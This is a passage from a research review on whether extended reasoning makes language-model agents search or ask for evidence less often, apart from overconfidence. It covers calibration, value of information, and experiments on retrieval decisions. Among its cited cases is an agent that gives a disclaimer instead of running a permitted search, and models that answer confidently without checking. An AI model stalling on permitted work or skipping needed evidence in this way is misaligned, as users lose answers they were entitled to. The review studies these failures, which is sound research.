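# Does extended reasoning make language models seek less evidence, apart from making them overconfident?

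## The question and the concepts it rests on

Extended reasoning, or thinking, is text that a language model generates for itself before it answers or acts. It has raised accuracy on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. Many models that reason this way also work as agents, meaning they can search the web, run code or ask the user a question during a task. Such a model can often settle a point either by reasoning about it or by looking it up. The question is whether longer reasoning makes models look things up less and, if so, whether overconfidence fully explains the change.

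Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, describe an agent that reasoned instead of searching. They tested agents built on Qwen3, a family of openly available models, on GAIA, a benchmark of planning and tool use. One question had a one-word answer that depended on a versioned online document. With thinking switched on, the agent reasoned about whether it could reach the document, wrongly concluded that it could not, and returned a disclaimer without ever using its search tool. Żywot and colleagues call this premature closure.

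In another of their examples, the agent had to name the prime minister of the first place mentioned in the Book of Esther, as of April 1977. With thinking off, it searched for the place, then for India's prime minister in that month, and correctly answered Morarji Desai. With thinking on, it searched only for the place and wrongly answered Amir-Abbas Hoveyda, who was prime minister of Iran.

Overconfidence is one possible explanation for the missing search. The reasoning may have made the model so confident that a search seemed unnecessary. Or the model may have treated its reasoning as sufficient regardless of its confidence, so that it would have answered even if it had put its chance of being right at 60%. Training a model to report its confidence honestly should restore the search in the first case but would do little in the second. The examples cannot show which explanation is right,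 because Żywot and colleagues report tool calls and answers but no measure of confidence. They also picked questions on which switching thinking on changed the outcome, and on some of these the model searched more with thinking on, going from two searches to seven in one case and from three to fifteen in another.

However, a search agent can stop searching and answer even when it reports that it can't answer confidently. Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, trained small search agents and asked the same model, in a separate pass at each step, whether it could answer the question confidently. They counted a step as "under-search" when the model leaned towards "no" but the agent answered anyway. Their training method rewards agreement between belief and action, and after about 100 training steps it mostly kept under-search below the rate of a comparison method. They did not vary the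 amount of thinking, so their result doesn't show whether reasoning causes under-search.

### Reasoning models and thinking budgets

Developers usually produce a reasoning model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kind of reasoning that earned high scores more likely. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude 3.7, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 among the models trained this way. The main part of the score is often very simple. For example, Qi and colleagues ran five attempts at each question and gave no reward unless the final answer exactly matched the reference answer.

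A reward of this kind does not depend on how the model reached its answer. A lucky guess earns as much as a fact that the model looked up. Some developers add a price for outside help. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that can pay to query stronger models, with the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 - \lambda \hat{C}),$$

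where $\hat{C}$ is the normalised cost of the attempt and $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts. If $\lambda$ were 0.2, a correct answer with a cost of 0.5 would earn 0.9, and a wrong answer would earn nothing however cheap it was. Under such a reward a model learns to query when the answer is likely to improve by more than the price. How much evidence a model seeks therefore depends partly on what its training paid for. A comparison between a reasoning model and a different, non-reasoning model mixes this influence with that of the reasoning itself, which is why comparisons within a single model carry more weight.

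Researchers use a switch, an effort level or a budget of tokens (words or parts of words) to vary how much a given model thinks. Żywot and colleagues used a switch to turn thinking off, on for the planning component alone, or on throughout. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, ran one group of models at low and high effort and capped another group's written reasoning at 500 tokens. These settings are not interchangeable. A model still reasons at low effort, so a comparison of effort levels has no condition without reasoning. A token budget sets only a maximum, and a model may use far fewer tokens.

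### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model thinks, takes an action such as a search, observes the result, and thinks again. ReAct is a method for interleaving reasoning with tool use. According to *MemRetriever* (2026), ReAct and the work that followed it showed that an explicit loop often does better than answering in one pass.

The search agent's prompt in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) requires the model to reason each time it receives new information. The model may search as many times as it wants, and it may answer directly once it finds "no further external knowledge needed". The model therefore judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and it does so after a passage of its own reasoning. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, the model at turn $t$ has the question $q$ and the search history $h_t$, and chooses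 between SEARCH, which adds passages to the history, and ANSWER, which ends the run.

### How researchers elicit confidence

The simplest way to learn how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it for a number. In their basic prompt, Mei and colleagues ask for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. This works with any model, including commercial ones that expose only their text. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) caution that models tend to give high, round numbers and that the wording of the prompt affects how well those numbers match accuracy.

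A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers with access to these probabilities can read the model's confidence from them. Qi and colleagues ask the model whether it can answer, rescale the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to sum to one, and compute a belief score $b = P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{No})$. If the rescaled probability of "Yes" is 0.3, the score is −0.4, and they treat the model as believing that it needs more evidence.

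Repeated sampling measures confidence by asking the model the same question several times and calculating the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven out of ten match, the confidence is 70%. Researchers have to group answers by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method multiplies the compute needed by the number of samples. Lin and colleagues also point out that an agent's repeated runs may differ because its tools returned different results, rather than because the model was unsure.

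These measures may disagree, and a model can be confident about more than one thing. Lin and colleagues cite work in which agents' confidence that a tool call was warranted and their confidence in the final answer erred in different directions. A study that holds confidence equal does so for one measure of one kind of confidence, and how much its result proves depends on which measure and kind it uses.

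### Calibration and its measurement

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Formally, $\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every level $p$ that the model states. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). Mei and colleagues sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compute

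$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in a group and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ its average confidence. The following invented example has 100 answers in three groups.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
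| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12. The model is overconfident in the top row and underconfident in the bottom row, and both gaps add to the total because the formula uses absolute values. The ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Lin and colleagues note that the ECE also changes with the number and width of the groups.

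A low ECE does not make confidence useful for deciding when to search. The model in the example is right on 68 answers out of 100. If it stated 68% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not show which questions needed checking. Even confidence that separates easy questions from hard ones is not enough to decide whether to search, because the decision also depends on the value of information, which is how much another piece of evidence is expected to improve the outcome.

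### Evidence-seeking and its neighbours

Evidence-seeking is any action that brings in information the model does not yet have, such as a search, a tool call, a test or a question to the user. The appropriate action depends on what is missing. Lin and colleagues match ambiguity in a request with a clarifying question, and a gap in the model's knowledge with retrieval.

Abstaining, or declining to answer, can look as cautious as searching, but it gathers no evidence. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models multiple-choice questions about news from after the models' training, with an option to reply that there was not enough information. Mistral Small had a search tool but did not use it on 152 of 191 such questions. It abstained on 90 of the 152, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. On the 39 questions where it did search,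 it was right 38 times. Counting only abstentions would therefore make the model look cautious on questions it could probably have answered by searching. The experiment is small, with one run per question, and the instructions told Mistral Small to search only for current information or obscure facts it did not know. The model may also have abstained so often more out of general habit than because it recognized that it lacked information. Searching can also interfere with abstaining. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones.

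Reasoning for longer is also different from seeking evidence, although it may draw out knowledge the model already has. Lee and colleagues tested how well it can substitute for outside information. They took failed reasoning from eight small and mid-sized models, cut it off at several points, and added either a prompt to reflect ("Wait, let me double-check"), a short piece of relevant information that did not give away the answer, or information from an unrelated problem. They measured how often the continuations reached the correct answer. On problems where the model's own continuations had never succeeded, unrelated information did little, reflection helped modestly, and relevant information helped far more. Reflection mostly made the model settle on answers it could already reach. Because the researchers supplied the information themselves, this part of their work shows how much information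 helps a model that has it, but not whether models seek it.

Reasoning can nevertheless replace a tool call. In another GAIA example from Żywot and colleagues, an agent had to find the minimum number of telephone towers needed to cover a row of houses. With thinking off, it ran a short program and correctly answered three, but with thinking on, it did the calculation in its own text instead of running a program and answered zero. The program's output would have been evidence in the sense used here, because the model did not have it beforehand.

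When a model adds caveats, states its assumptions or explains its answer at length, it gives the user information but gathers none, though this can easily be mistaken for diligence. The disclaimer in the opening case is an example. Asking the user a question counts as evidence-seeking, provided the agent waits for the reply and can act on it.

### Two forms of the hypothesis

In its strong form, the hypothesis is that extended reasoning reduces evidence-seeking at equal confidence. For the same questions, with the same evidence already in hand,

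$$\Pr(\text{seek} \mid c, \text{long reasoning}) < \Pr(\text{seek} \mid c, \text{short reasoning}),$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence. Suppose that a model with thinking off reports 70% confidence on a set of questions and searches on half of them. With thinking on, it again reports 70% on the same questions and searches on a fifth. Higher confidence cannot account for that drop, and what remains is the direct effect of reasoning. The drop would not automatically be a mistake, since a model that used to search too much might be moving towards the right amount.

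*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* found that needless searching was most pronounced in reasoning-style models, which gives some reason to doubt that extended reasoning makes models seek less evidence at all. But that result compares types of model that differ in training as well as in how much they reason. It is therefore stronger evidence against the general claim that reasoning models search too little than against the claim that extended reasoning makes a model search less at equal confidence.

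The weak form is that extended reasoning improves how models use evidence more than how they gather it. Guiomar and colleagues found this pattern in a game in which players collect clues and then make a choice. Extended reasoning reduced losses from poor use of clues by an average of 10.9 percentage points, and losses from poor choice of clues by 3.0. Gathering still improved, so the weak form can be true of a model that seeks no less evidence than before. The game also fixed the number of clues in advance, so players could not stop collecting too soon.

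The strong and weak forms need different tests, and later sections discuss them separately. To test the strong form, a study must vary the amount of reasoning and measure the model's confidence. To test the weak form, it needs a task that scores how well the model gathers evidence separately from how well it uses that evidence.

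## How a stopping error differs from a calibration error

A model makes a calibration error when it misjudges the probability that its current answer is right. The decision to seek evidence also depends on how likely the evidence is to improve the answer, how much a better answer is worth, and the resources needed to get the evidence. A perfectly calibrated model can still misjudge any of these and make a stopping error, which means ending the search when more evidence would be worth getting or continuing when it would not.

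### The value of evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives conditions under which the theorem holds. Gathering the evidence must not itself reduce the agent's utility. The evidence must be true, and exactly one of the possible findings must hold in any situation. The agent must update by conditionalization, so that its new probability for a claim equals its old probability for that claim given the finding. It must also choose the option with the highest expected utility. The expected gain from looking is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent sees some chance of a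 finding that would make its current choice no longer the best.

Most evidence costs something, if only time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to agents that can ask their user a question before acting. Let $b$ be the agent's beliefs and $V(b)$ the expected utility of the best action under those beliefs. If question $q$ has possible answers $y$, and $b_y$ is what the agent would believe after hearing $y$, then

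$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b), \qquad \text{NetVoI}(q) = \text{VoI}(q) - c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of asking. The agent should ask the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise act. The formula also shows why free evidence can't hurt on average. After any answer the agent could still take the action it would have taken without asking, so choosing the best action separately for each answer can't do worse.

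Searching for evidence can lead to a worse result on a particular occasion. In an example from Pettigrew, a person thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, so the person plans to stay in. They then learn that it is not raining. Going out now has an expected value of 10, so they go out, find that it is windy, and get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in. A single good or bad result therefore doesn't show whether a model was right to search or to skip the search, so researchers have to judge stopping decisions over many cases or from known probabilities.

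The theorem also assumes that the agent uses evidence well, which language models may not do. A search is worth less to a model that misreads the results. Guiomar and colleagues found that extended reasoning improved the use of clues, so reasoning could make evidence more valuable to a model even though it also makes some evidence unnecessary.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model favours A, and its favoured answer is right 70% of the time on questions of this kind. A correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. The model can run one test, which deducts 0.05 points and gives the correct answer 80% of the time, whether that answer is A or B.

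Without the test, the model answers A and is right with probability 0.70. If it buys the test, the result is A with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and A is then correct with probability 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. The result is B with probability 0.38, and B is then correct with probability 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The model should therefore follow the test either way, and it will be right with probability 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80. The test is worth 0.10 and costs 0.05, so the model should buy it. The test will turn a right answer into a wrong one in 14% of cases and a wrong answer into a right one in 24%.

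With numbers like these, the value of the test is its accuracy minus the model's, or zero if the model is already more accurate. The table shows four ways a model might end up skipping the test.

| Situation | True chance of being right | Believed chance | Believed test accuracy | Cost acted on | Perceived net value | Is skipping right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.05 | No |
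| Test underrated | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.05 | No |
| Test overpriced | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.15 | −0.05 | No |
| Reasoning raised accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Yes |

The overconfident model predicts that it would keep answer A even after a test result of B, so it assigns the test no value. A model that estimates the test's accuracy at only 60% also assigns it no value, even though it estimates its own accuracy correctly. A model that overestimates the penalty for using the test estimates the full gain of 0.10 correctly but acts as if the penalty were 0.15. Each of these models loses 0.05 per question by skipping the test.

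A calibration measurement would detect only the overconfident model. Over many such questions, its expected calibration error would be 0.20, while the error would be zero for the models that underrate the test or overestimate its cost. The agent that Żywot and colleagues saw give up on an online document seems to have underrated its tools in this way, misjudging the search rather than an answer.

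In the table's last row, reasoning has raised the model's accuracy to 0.9. This model is as confident as the overconfident one and also skips the test, but here skipping it is correct. The two models differ only in their accuracy without the test. A study that records confidence and searches, but not how often the unaided answers are right, can't distinguish improvement from overconfidence.

Miscalibration can also be harmless. A model with confidence of 0.74 when the truth is 0.70 is overconfident, but its estimated gain from the test is 0.06, above the price of 0.05, so it still buys the test. At 0.76, it would skip the test. An error changes the stopping decision only if it moves the model's confidence across the threshold, which here is 0.75, so a small error near the threshold can do more damage than a large one far from it.

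### When evidence comes one piece at a time

Agents can usually search again, so they must also decide when to stop. The mathematics of stopping began in statistics with *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses by tracking how much more likely the data so far would be under one than under the other. The investigator stops when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. The limits depend on the error rates the investigator will accept. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) treated the general problem of choosing among several actions, in which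 both inappropriate actions and additional samples are penalized. A search agent faces a similar trade-off between making more queries and risking a wrong answer.

Suppose the model in the worked example can now buy the test repeatedly, with independent errors. Each result multiplies the odds by four in favour of the answer it supports. The odds start at 7 to 3 for A. If the first result is A, they become 28 to 3, and another test isn't worth its price. If the first result is B, they become 12 to 7 for B, and the model should test again. A second B makes the odds 48 to 7, and the model should stop and answer B. If the second result is A instead, the odds return to 7 to 3 for A, so the model should test again. Following this rule, it buys about 1.6 tests per question, is right about 90% of the time and earns 0.81 after costs. It would earn 0.75 with exactly one test and 0.70 with none.

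A first test can be worth running because the model has the option to continue, even when a single test would not be. A model with a correct belief of 0.76 would skip a single test with an expected value of 0.75, but the expected value rises to about 0.82 if the model allows for a second test. A perfectly calibrated model that treats every search as its last will therefore stop too soon. This depends on later searches bringing something new. Two searches that return copies of the same page provide no more evidence than one and take twice the effort.

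An agent can also think for longer instead of searching or answering. Standard probability theory doesn't account for this, since it assumes that a rational agent already knows everything its evidence implies. Pettigrew, building on a proposal by the philosopher Ian Hacking, drops the assumption and treats reasoning as a way of learning, with an expected value that can be weighed against the resources it uses. He adapts an example from the philosopher Jane Friedman in which a glazier is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building for a lucrative bid. She overhears that Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west and could work out which way Park Avenue runs, but she should keep counting because the conclusion isn't worth the distraction. If she overheard someone describing the symptoms of a stroke, she should stop counting and think. By this standard, a language model that replaces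 a search with reasoning makes a mistake only when the reasoning is worth less than the search, after accounting for the resources each uses. Reasoning may be the better choice for a calculation, but the model has to search to find out what is on a web page today.

### Why a confidence threshold is not a stopping rule

Many systems search or ask a question whenever confidence falls below a fixed level. This works if every question has the same stakes, the same costs and equally useful evidence. In the worked example, the model's confidence stays at 0.7 however much a correct answer pays, but the value of the test changes. The test would be worth 1.00 if a correct answer paid 10 instead of 1, and 0.04, less than its price, if a correct answer paid 0.4.

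Dong and colleagues tested the point by mixing two guessing games, in which a correct animal guess was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, an agent that estimated the value of each question scored 14.14, while an agent using the best confidence threshold they tried scored 11.49. Across all tasks and penalties, the value-estimating agent matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. It estimated these values by prompting the language model for probabilities, so the method also depends on how good those probabilities are.

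The likely usefulness of the next piece of evidence matters as much as the stakes. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a separate program that decides how many tools to give an agent before the agent starts work. When a task needs every tool in an unknown set, adding one more tool helps only if it completes the set. Suppose that in each of two tasks, the tools chosen so far are sufficient with probability 0.5. The next tool would complete the set with probability 0.4 in the first task and 0.02 in the second. If adding the tool carries a penalty of 0.1, the program should add it only in the first task. Feng and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly calibrated estimate of sufficiency can lead to stopping at the wrong point. On a set of retail tasks, their rule beat one that applied a threshold to predicted sufficiency in all ten settings they tried,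 and the difference was clear in nine.

Lin and colleagues make a similar argument about oversight of agents. Two runs may be equally likely to fail, but sending an email to the wrong person is harder to undo than opening the wrong file. They define the advantage of an intervention as the expected utility with it minus the expected utility without it, and relate this to the value of information. They also point out that a language model has to estimate what an observation is worth, because it lacks the explicit model of its environment that classical decision theory generally supplies for calculating this. The estimate can be wrong even where the language model's confidence is sound.

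An experiment on a small reasoning model shows how much these distinctions matter for the hypothesis. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 questions about obscure facts and let it retrieve documents once before answering. Retrieving multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.65, so the model should retrieve when

$$\gamma\,p_{\text{ret}} \geq p_{\text{da}},$$

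where $p_{\text{ret}}$ is its chance of being right after retrieval and $p_{\text{da}}$ its chance of being right without it.

| Condition | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| Thinking off | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Thinking on | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Thinking on, with calibrated confidence supplied | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

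Thinking cut retrieval by more than a third and reduced accuracy by 12 points, as the hypothesis would predict, but the reward rose because retrieval carried a large penalty. The first two rows imply that, for a question of average difficulty, retrieval raised the expected reward only when $\gamma$ was above about 0.39. With thinking off, the model retrieved almost regardless of the penalty, so at least some of the retrieval that thinking removed was not worth the penalty.

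The thinking model's decisions were still far from ideal. According to Ding and colleagues, it often answered if it could produce a plausible candidate and retrieved otherwise, and the price of retrieval had only a weak effect on its choice. Its stated confidence was also very poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.618 that a statistical correction reduced to 0.029. Giving the model the corrected figures barely changed how often it retrieved, but its retrieval decisions then tracked the price better. The experiment shows that a fall in evidence-seeking can be an improvement overall even when individual decisions remain bad. It doesn't show how much of the fall came from higher confidence.

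### Splitting a fall in evidence-seeking into two parts

A standard identity answers that question if a study has recorded confidence in both conditions. Let $S$ mean that the model seeks evidence, let 1 and 0 stand for with and without extended reasoning, and let $c$ be a level of confidence. Then

$$P(S\mid 1)-P(S\mid 0)=\sum_c P(S\mid 1,c)\,[P(c\mid 1)-P(c\mid 0)]+\sum_c [P(S\mid 1,c)-P(S\mid 0,c)]\,P(c\mid 0).$$

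The first sum is the effect through confidence, the change in seeking that occurs because reasoning moves cases from one level of confidence to another. The second sum is the direct effect, the change in seeking at each level of confidence. The identity follows from adding and subtracting $\sum_c P(S\mid 1,c)\,P(c\mid 0)$, the rate of seeking the model would show if it behaved as it does in reasoning mode but kept its original mix of confidence levels.

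The following figures are invented.

| Confidence | Share of cases, thinking off | Seeking, thinking off | Share of cases, thinking on | Seeking, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 80% | 25% | 60% |
| High | 50% | 20% | 75% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 100% | 22.5% |

Thinking reduces evidence seeking by 27.5 percentage points. It moves a quarter of all cases from low to high confidence, where the thinking model seeks evidence 50 points less often, and this shift accounts for 12.5 points of the fall. Thinking also reduces seeking at a given confidence level, by 20 points at low confidence and 10 at high confidence. Without thinking, half of the cases are at each level, so this direct effect averages 15 points.

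The split depends partly on the choice of baseline. If the shift in confidence is weighted by how often the model seeks evidence with thinking off, and the change in behaviour by the mix of confidence levels with thinking on, the parts become 15 points through confidence and 12.5 through the direct effect. Both versions are correct, and a study should report both, particularly if a different part is larger in each.

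### What the split can and cannot show

Extended reasoning can reduce searching by raising a model's confidence without making it overconfident. In the invented figures, a quarter of cases moved from low to high confidence, which would be justified if reasoning had solved those questions. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) uses a simplified model to describe a case where the increase is unjustified, because more reasoning raises confidence in an early guess without making it more likely to be right. To find out which has happened, researchers have to make the language model answer without searching in both conditions and score the answers.

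A more serious problem is that reasoning changes which questions fall into each confidence level. Suppose that the 50 low-confidence cases out of 100 consist of 25 puzzles, on which the model always seeks evidence, and 25 obscure facts, on which it seeks evidence 60% of the time. The average is 80%, as in the table. With reasoning, the model solves the puzzles, which move to high confidence. Only the obscure facts stay at low confidence, so the low-confidence rate falls to 60%. The calculation would count this as a direct effect of 10 points, even though the model seeks evidence on the obscure facts as often as before.

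Comparing the same questions in both conditions removes this error, because the obscure facts would then be compared with themselves, but it doesn't remove every error of this kind. For example, the model could learn by thinking that a search is unlikely to help with a question, without becoming more or less confident in its answer. It would then be right to seek less evidence at the same confidence. We can call the second sum the effect of reasoning on behaviour at fixed confidence only if we assume that nothing else about the question influences both confidence and seeking. That assumption is hard to defend when researchers only observe confidence.

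Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty of telling the two errors apart by giving the model the probabilities. Ding and colleagues did so in a game where one of three boxes held a prize. The instructions gave the probability for each box, and the model could either commit to a box or give up some reward to check one. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B followed the reference policy in 20% of games and had an average reward of 0.436. With thinking on and the same probabilities, it followed the policy in 94% of games and averaged 0.625, close to the policy's own 0.649. Reasoning must therefore have improved how the model acted on the probabilities. The scores measure the quality of its decisions, but not whether it checked more boxes or fewer. The game also required arithmetic on given numbers, which reasoning helps with, whereas an ordinary search agent has to judge its own knowledge.

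Whether reasoning appears to reduce evidence seeking directly also depends on which kind of confidence a study measures. A model may separately judge how likely its answer is to be right and whether it has enough evidence to stop. Reasoning could raise the second judgment while leaving the first at 60%. A study that recorded only confidence in the answer would then find a direct effect, which might disappear if the study also recorded judged sufficiency. The strong form of the hypothesis would be true with respect to answer confidence, but it would be more complete to say that reasoning had made the model overestimate how complete its evidence was. Coarse or noisy measurement also tends to make an effect that runs through confidence look direct. If a study puts every confidence level from 5% to 50% in one low-confidence group, reasoning may raise confidence within that group, and the resulting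 fall in seeking will look direct.

### Other causes of a direct effect

Even if these checks still show a fall in evidence seeking, the cause may not be that the model treats its reasoning as a substitute for evidence. Training is an obvious alternative explanation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems rewards answers that a model works out alone, and the model may carry that habit into tasks that offer a search tool. If thinking mode resembles those training problems more than non-thinking mode does, switching it on could bring out the habit. The cause would then be an association learned in training, and the same amount of reasoning might not reduce evidence seeking in a model trained with tools.

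Training can also instill a fixed habit of gathering evidence. In another task from Ding and colleagues, the model had to read a data file whose format it didn't know, and testing the format before running its code was sometimes worthwhile. After reinforcement learning it always tested first, however heavily testing was penalized relative to running the code. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) warn in *CaRT* that a model trained on examples of successful stopping may learn to stop merely because a dialogue is long or the last statement sounds confident. A long, confident-sounding passage of reasoning could provide both cues without changing the model's stated confidence.

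Limits on tokens or turns can produce the same pattern mechanically. Suppose an agent has 8,000 tokens for a task and each search uses 2,000. If thinking takes 5,000, the agent has room for only one search instead of four. If the model has information about the limit, it may also save its remaining tokens for the answer. In the worked example, the agent would appear to act on a cost of 0.15, but the higher cost would be real because reasoning had used up tokens needed for searching.

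Output format can also affect whether a search is recorded. A model may write a search request inside its thinking, while the surrounding software carries out only requests that appear afterwards. The log would then contain no search even though the model attempted one. Thinking mode may also use a different prompt template or sampling settings, and long reasoning puts more text between the instruction to use tools and the point where the model decides whether to use them. None of these causes would show that reasoning makes a model treat less evidence as sufficient, and a small change to the software would remove some of them.

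### What a decisive comparison must hold fixed

The comparison has to use the same model weights and the same questions. The model should have the same evidence in every condition when it makes its decision, since a longer run may already have gathered more. Researchers should assign the amount of reasoning at random, because a model that chooses for itself will probably think longest about hard questions.

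Tools, prices, instructions and output format must also stay the same. Reasoning needs its own token allowance so that it doesn't use up the tokens needed for searches. Another condition could insert text of equal length that contains no reasoning about the question. If that text reduces evidence-seeking as much as reasoning does, context length is the more likely cause.

Researchers should measure confidence after the reasoning and before the model chooses whether to seek more evidence. They should do this in a separate copy of the run, so that asking about confidence doesn't influence the model's behaviour. They should record both the model's confidence in its answer and its judgment of whether the evidence is sufficient. In some tasks they should set the probabilities themselves, as in the box game. To detect the falls in the invented example with the usual statistical standards, a study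 with separate questions in each condition would need about 80 low-confidence cases per condition for the fall from 80% to 60%, and about 200 high-confidence cases per condition for the fall from 20% to 10%.

Finally, researchers need to know the value of the evidence independently of the model's opinion. In question-answering tasks, they can force the model to answer with and without a search in each condition, then compare the scores. This also shows whether reasoning has changed how much a search helps. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a benchmark called Ask2Decide, in which an agent questions people who hold facts missing from its records and then submits a plan. Each task is an optimization problem, so a solver can calculate how much worse the plan could be if a fact stayed unknown. As controls, the benchmark includes "twin" facts that don't change the best plan. Running such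 tasks with different amounts of reasoning would show whether a model that asks fewer questions has dropped only questions about the twins or also questions about facts its decision depends on.

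## What longer reasoning does to confidence and abstention

Most studies of how reasoning affects confidence have the model answer single questions after shorter or longer reasoning, usually with no search tool and no user to ask. Such studies can show whether reasoning raises a model's confidence and whether the rise is justified. Some also let the model decline to answer, which is the closest this format comes to letting it seek evidence. The results conflict, partly because the studies use "confidence" to mean different things.

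### Confidence at different reasoning budgets

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) is the source of a frequently quoted increase in overconfidence. The researchers took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels, asked models to predict them, and scored the levels from 0 to 3. They varied the thinking budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Its predictions were on average 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, predicting how experts had rated the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at a budget of 320 tokens.

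A model that predicts "very high" is guessing what the IPCC's authors wrote, and it may be quite unsure of the guess, so these figures do not measure its confidence in its own answers. Some reasoning made the model overstate how well established a claim was. That could make the model seek less evidence, since a settled claim seems to need no checking, but expected calibration error (ECE) usually measures a different error.

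Accuracy on the climate statements did not fall steadily with more thinking. It rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. With 300 statements, each figure has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the early gain may be noise.

When the set-up had the model search the web for each statement, accuracy rose to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than depth of reasoning. The increase probably exaggerates this difference, because the IPCC prints its labels beside the statements and a search can return the label itself. The set-up also didn't let the model choose whether to search.

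Mei and colleagues measured confidence in the model's own answers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. On average over five benchmarks, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose by much more. This makes sense because reasoning can solve a physics problem but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

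They then looked only at the questions that a model had answered wrongly at every level of effort. On these, the ECE rose between low and high effort by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, and Mei and colleagues infer that reasoning reinforced the mistakes. The way they selected the questions weakens that inference. If every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero in every confidence group, and the formula for the ECE reduces to

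$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{conf}(B_m),$$

which is simply the model's average confidence. This number can rise even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose that a model gets 50 of 100 questions right at low effort and states 50% confidence every time. At high effort it gets the same 50 right and 20 more, and states 70% every time. Its ECE over all 100 questions is zero at both levels. On the 30 questions that it got wrong both times, however, the ECE rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

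The finding is still relevant to evidence-seeking. A model that could recognize which questions it couldn't answer would have become less confident about them as it reasoned, but neither model did. Looking something up might also have helped with those questions. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of growing overconfidence, though, because it covers every question in the benchmark.

The effect also depends on what the model reasons about. In another test, Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it how likely the original answer was to be right. When they told the copy to look for flaws, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated, while Claude became more overconfident.

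### More attempts at questions of fact

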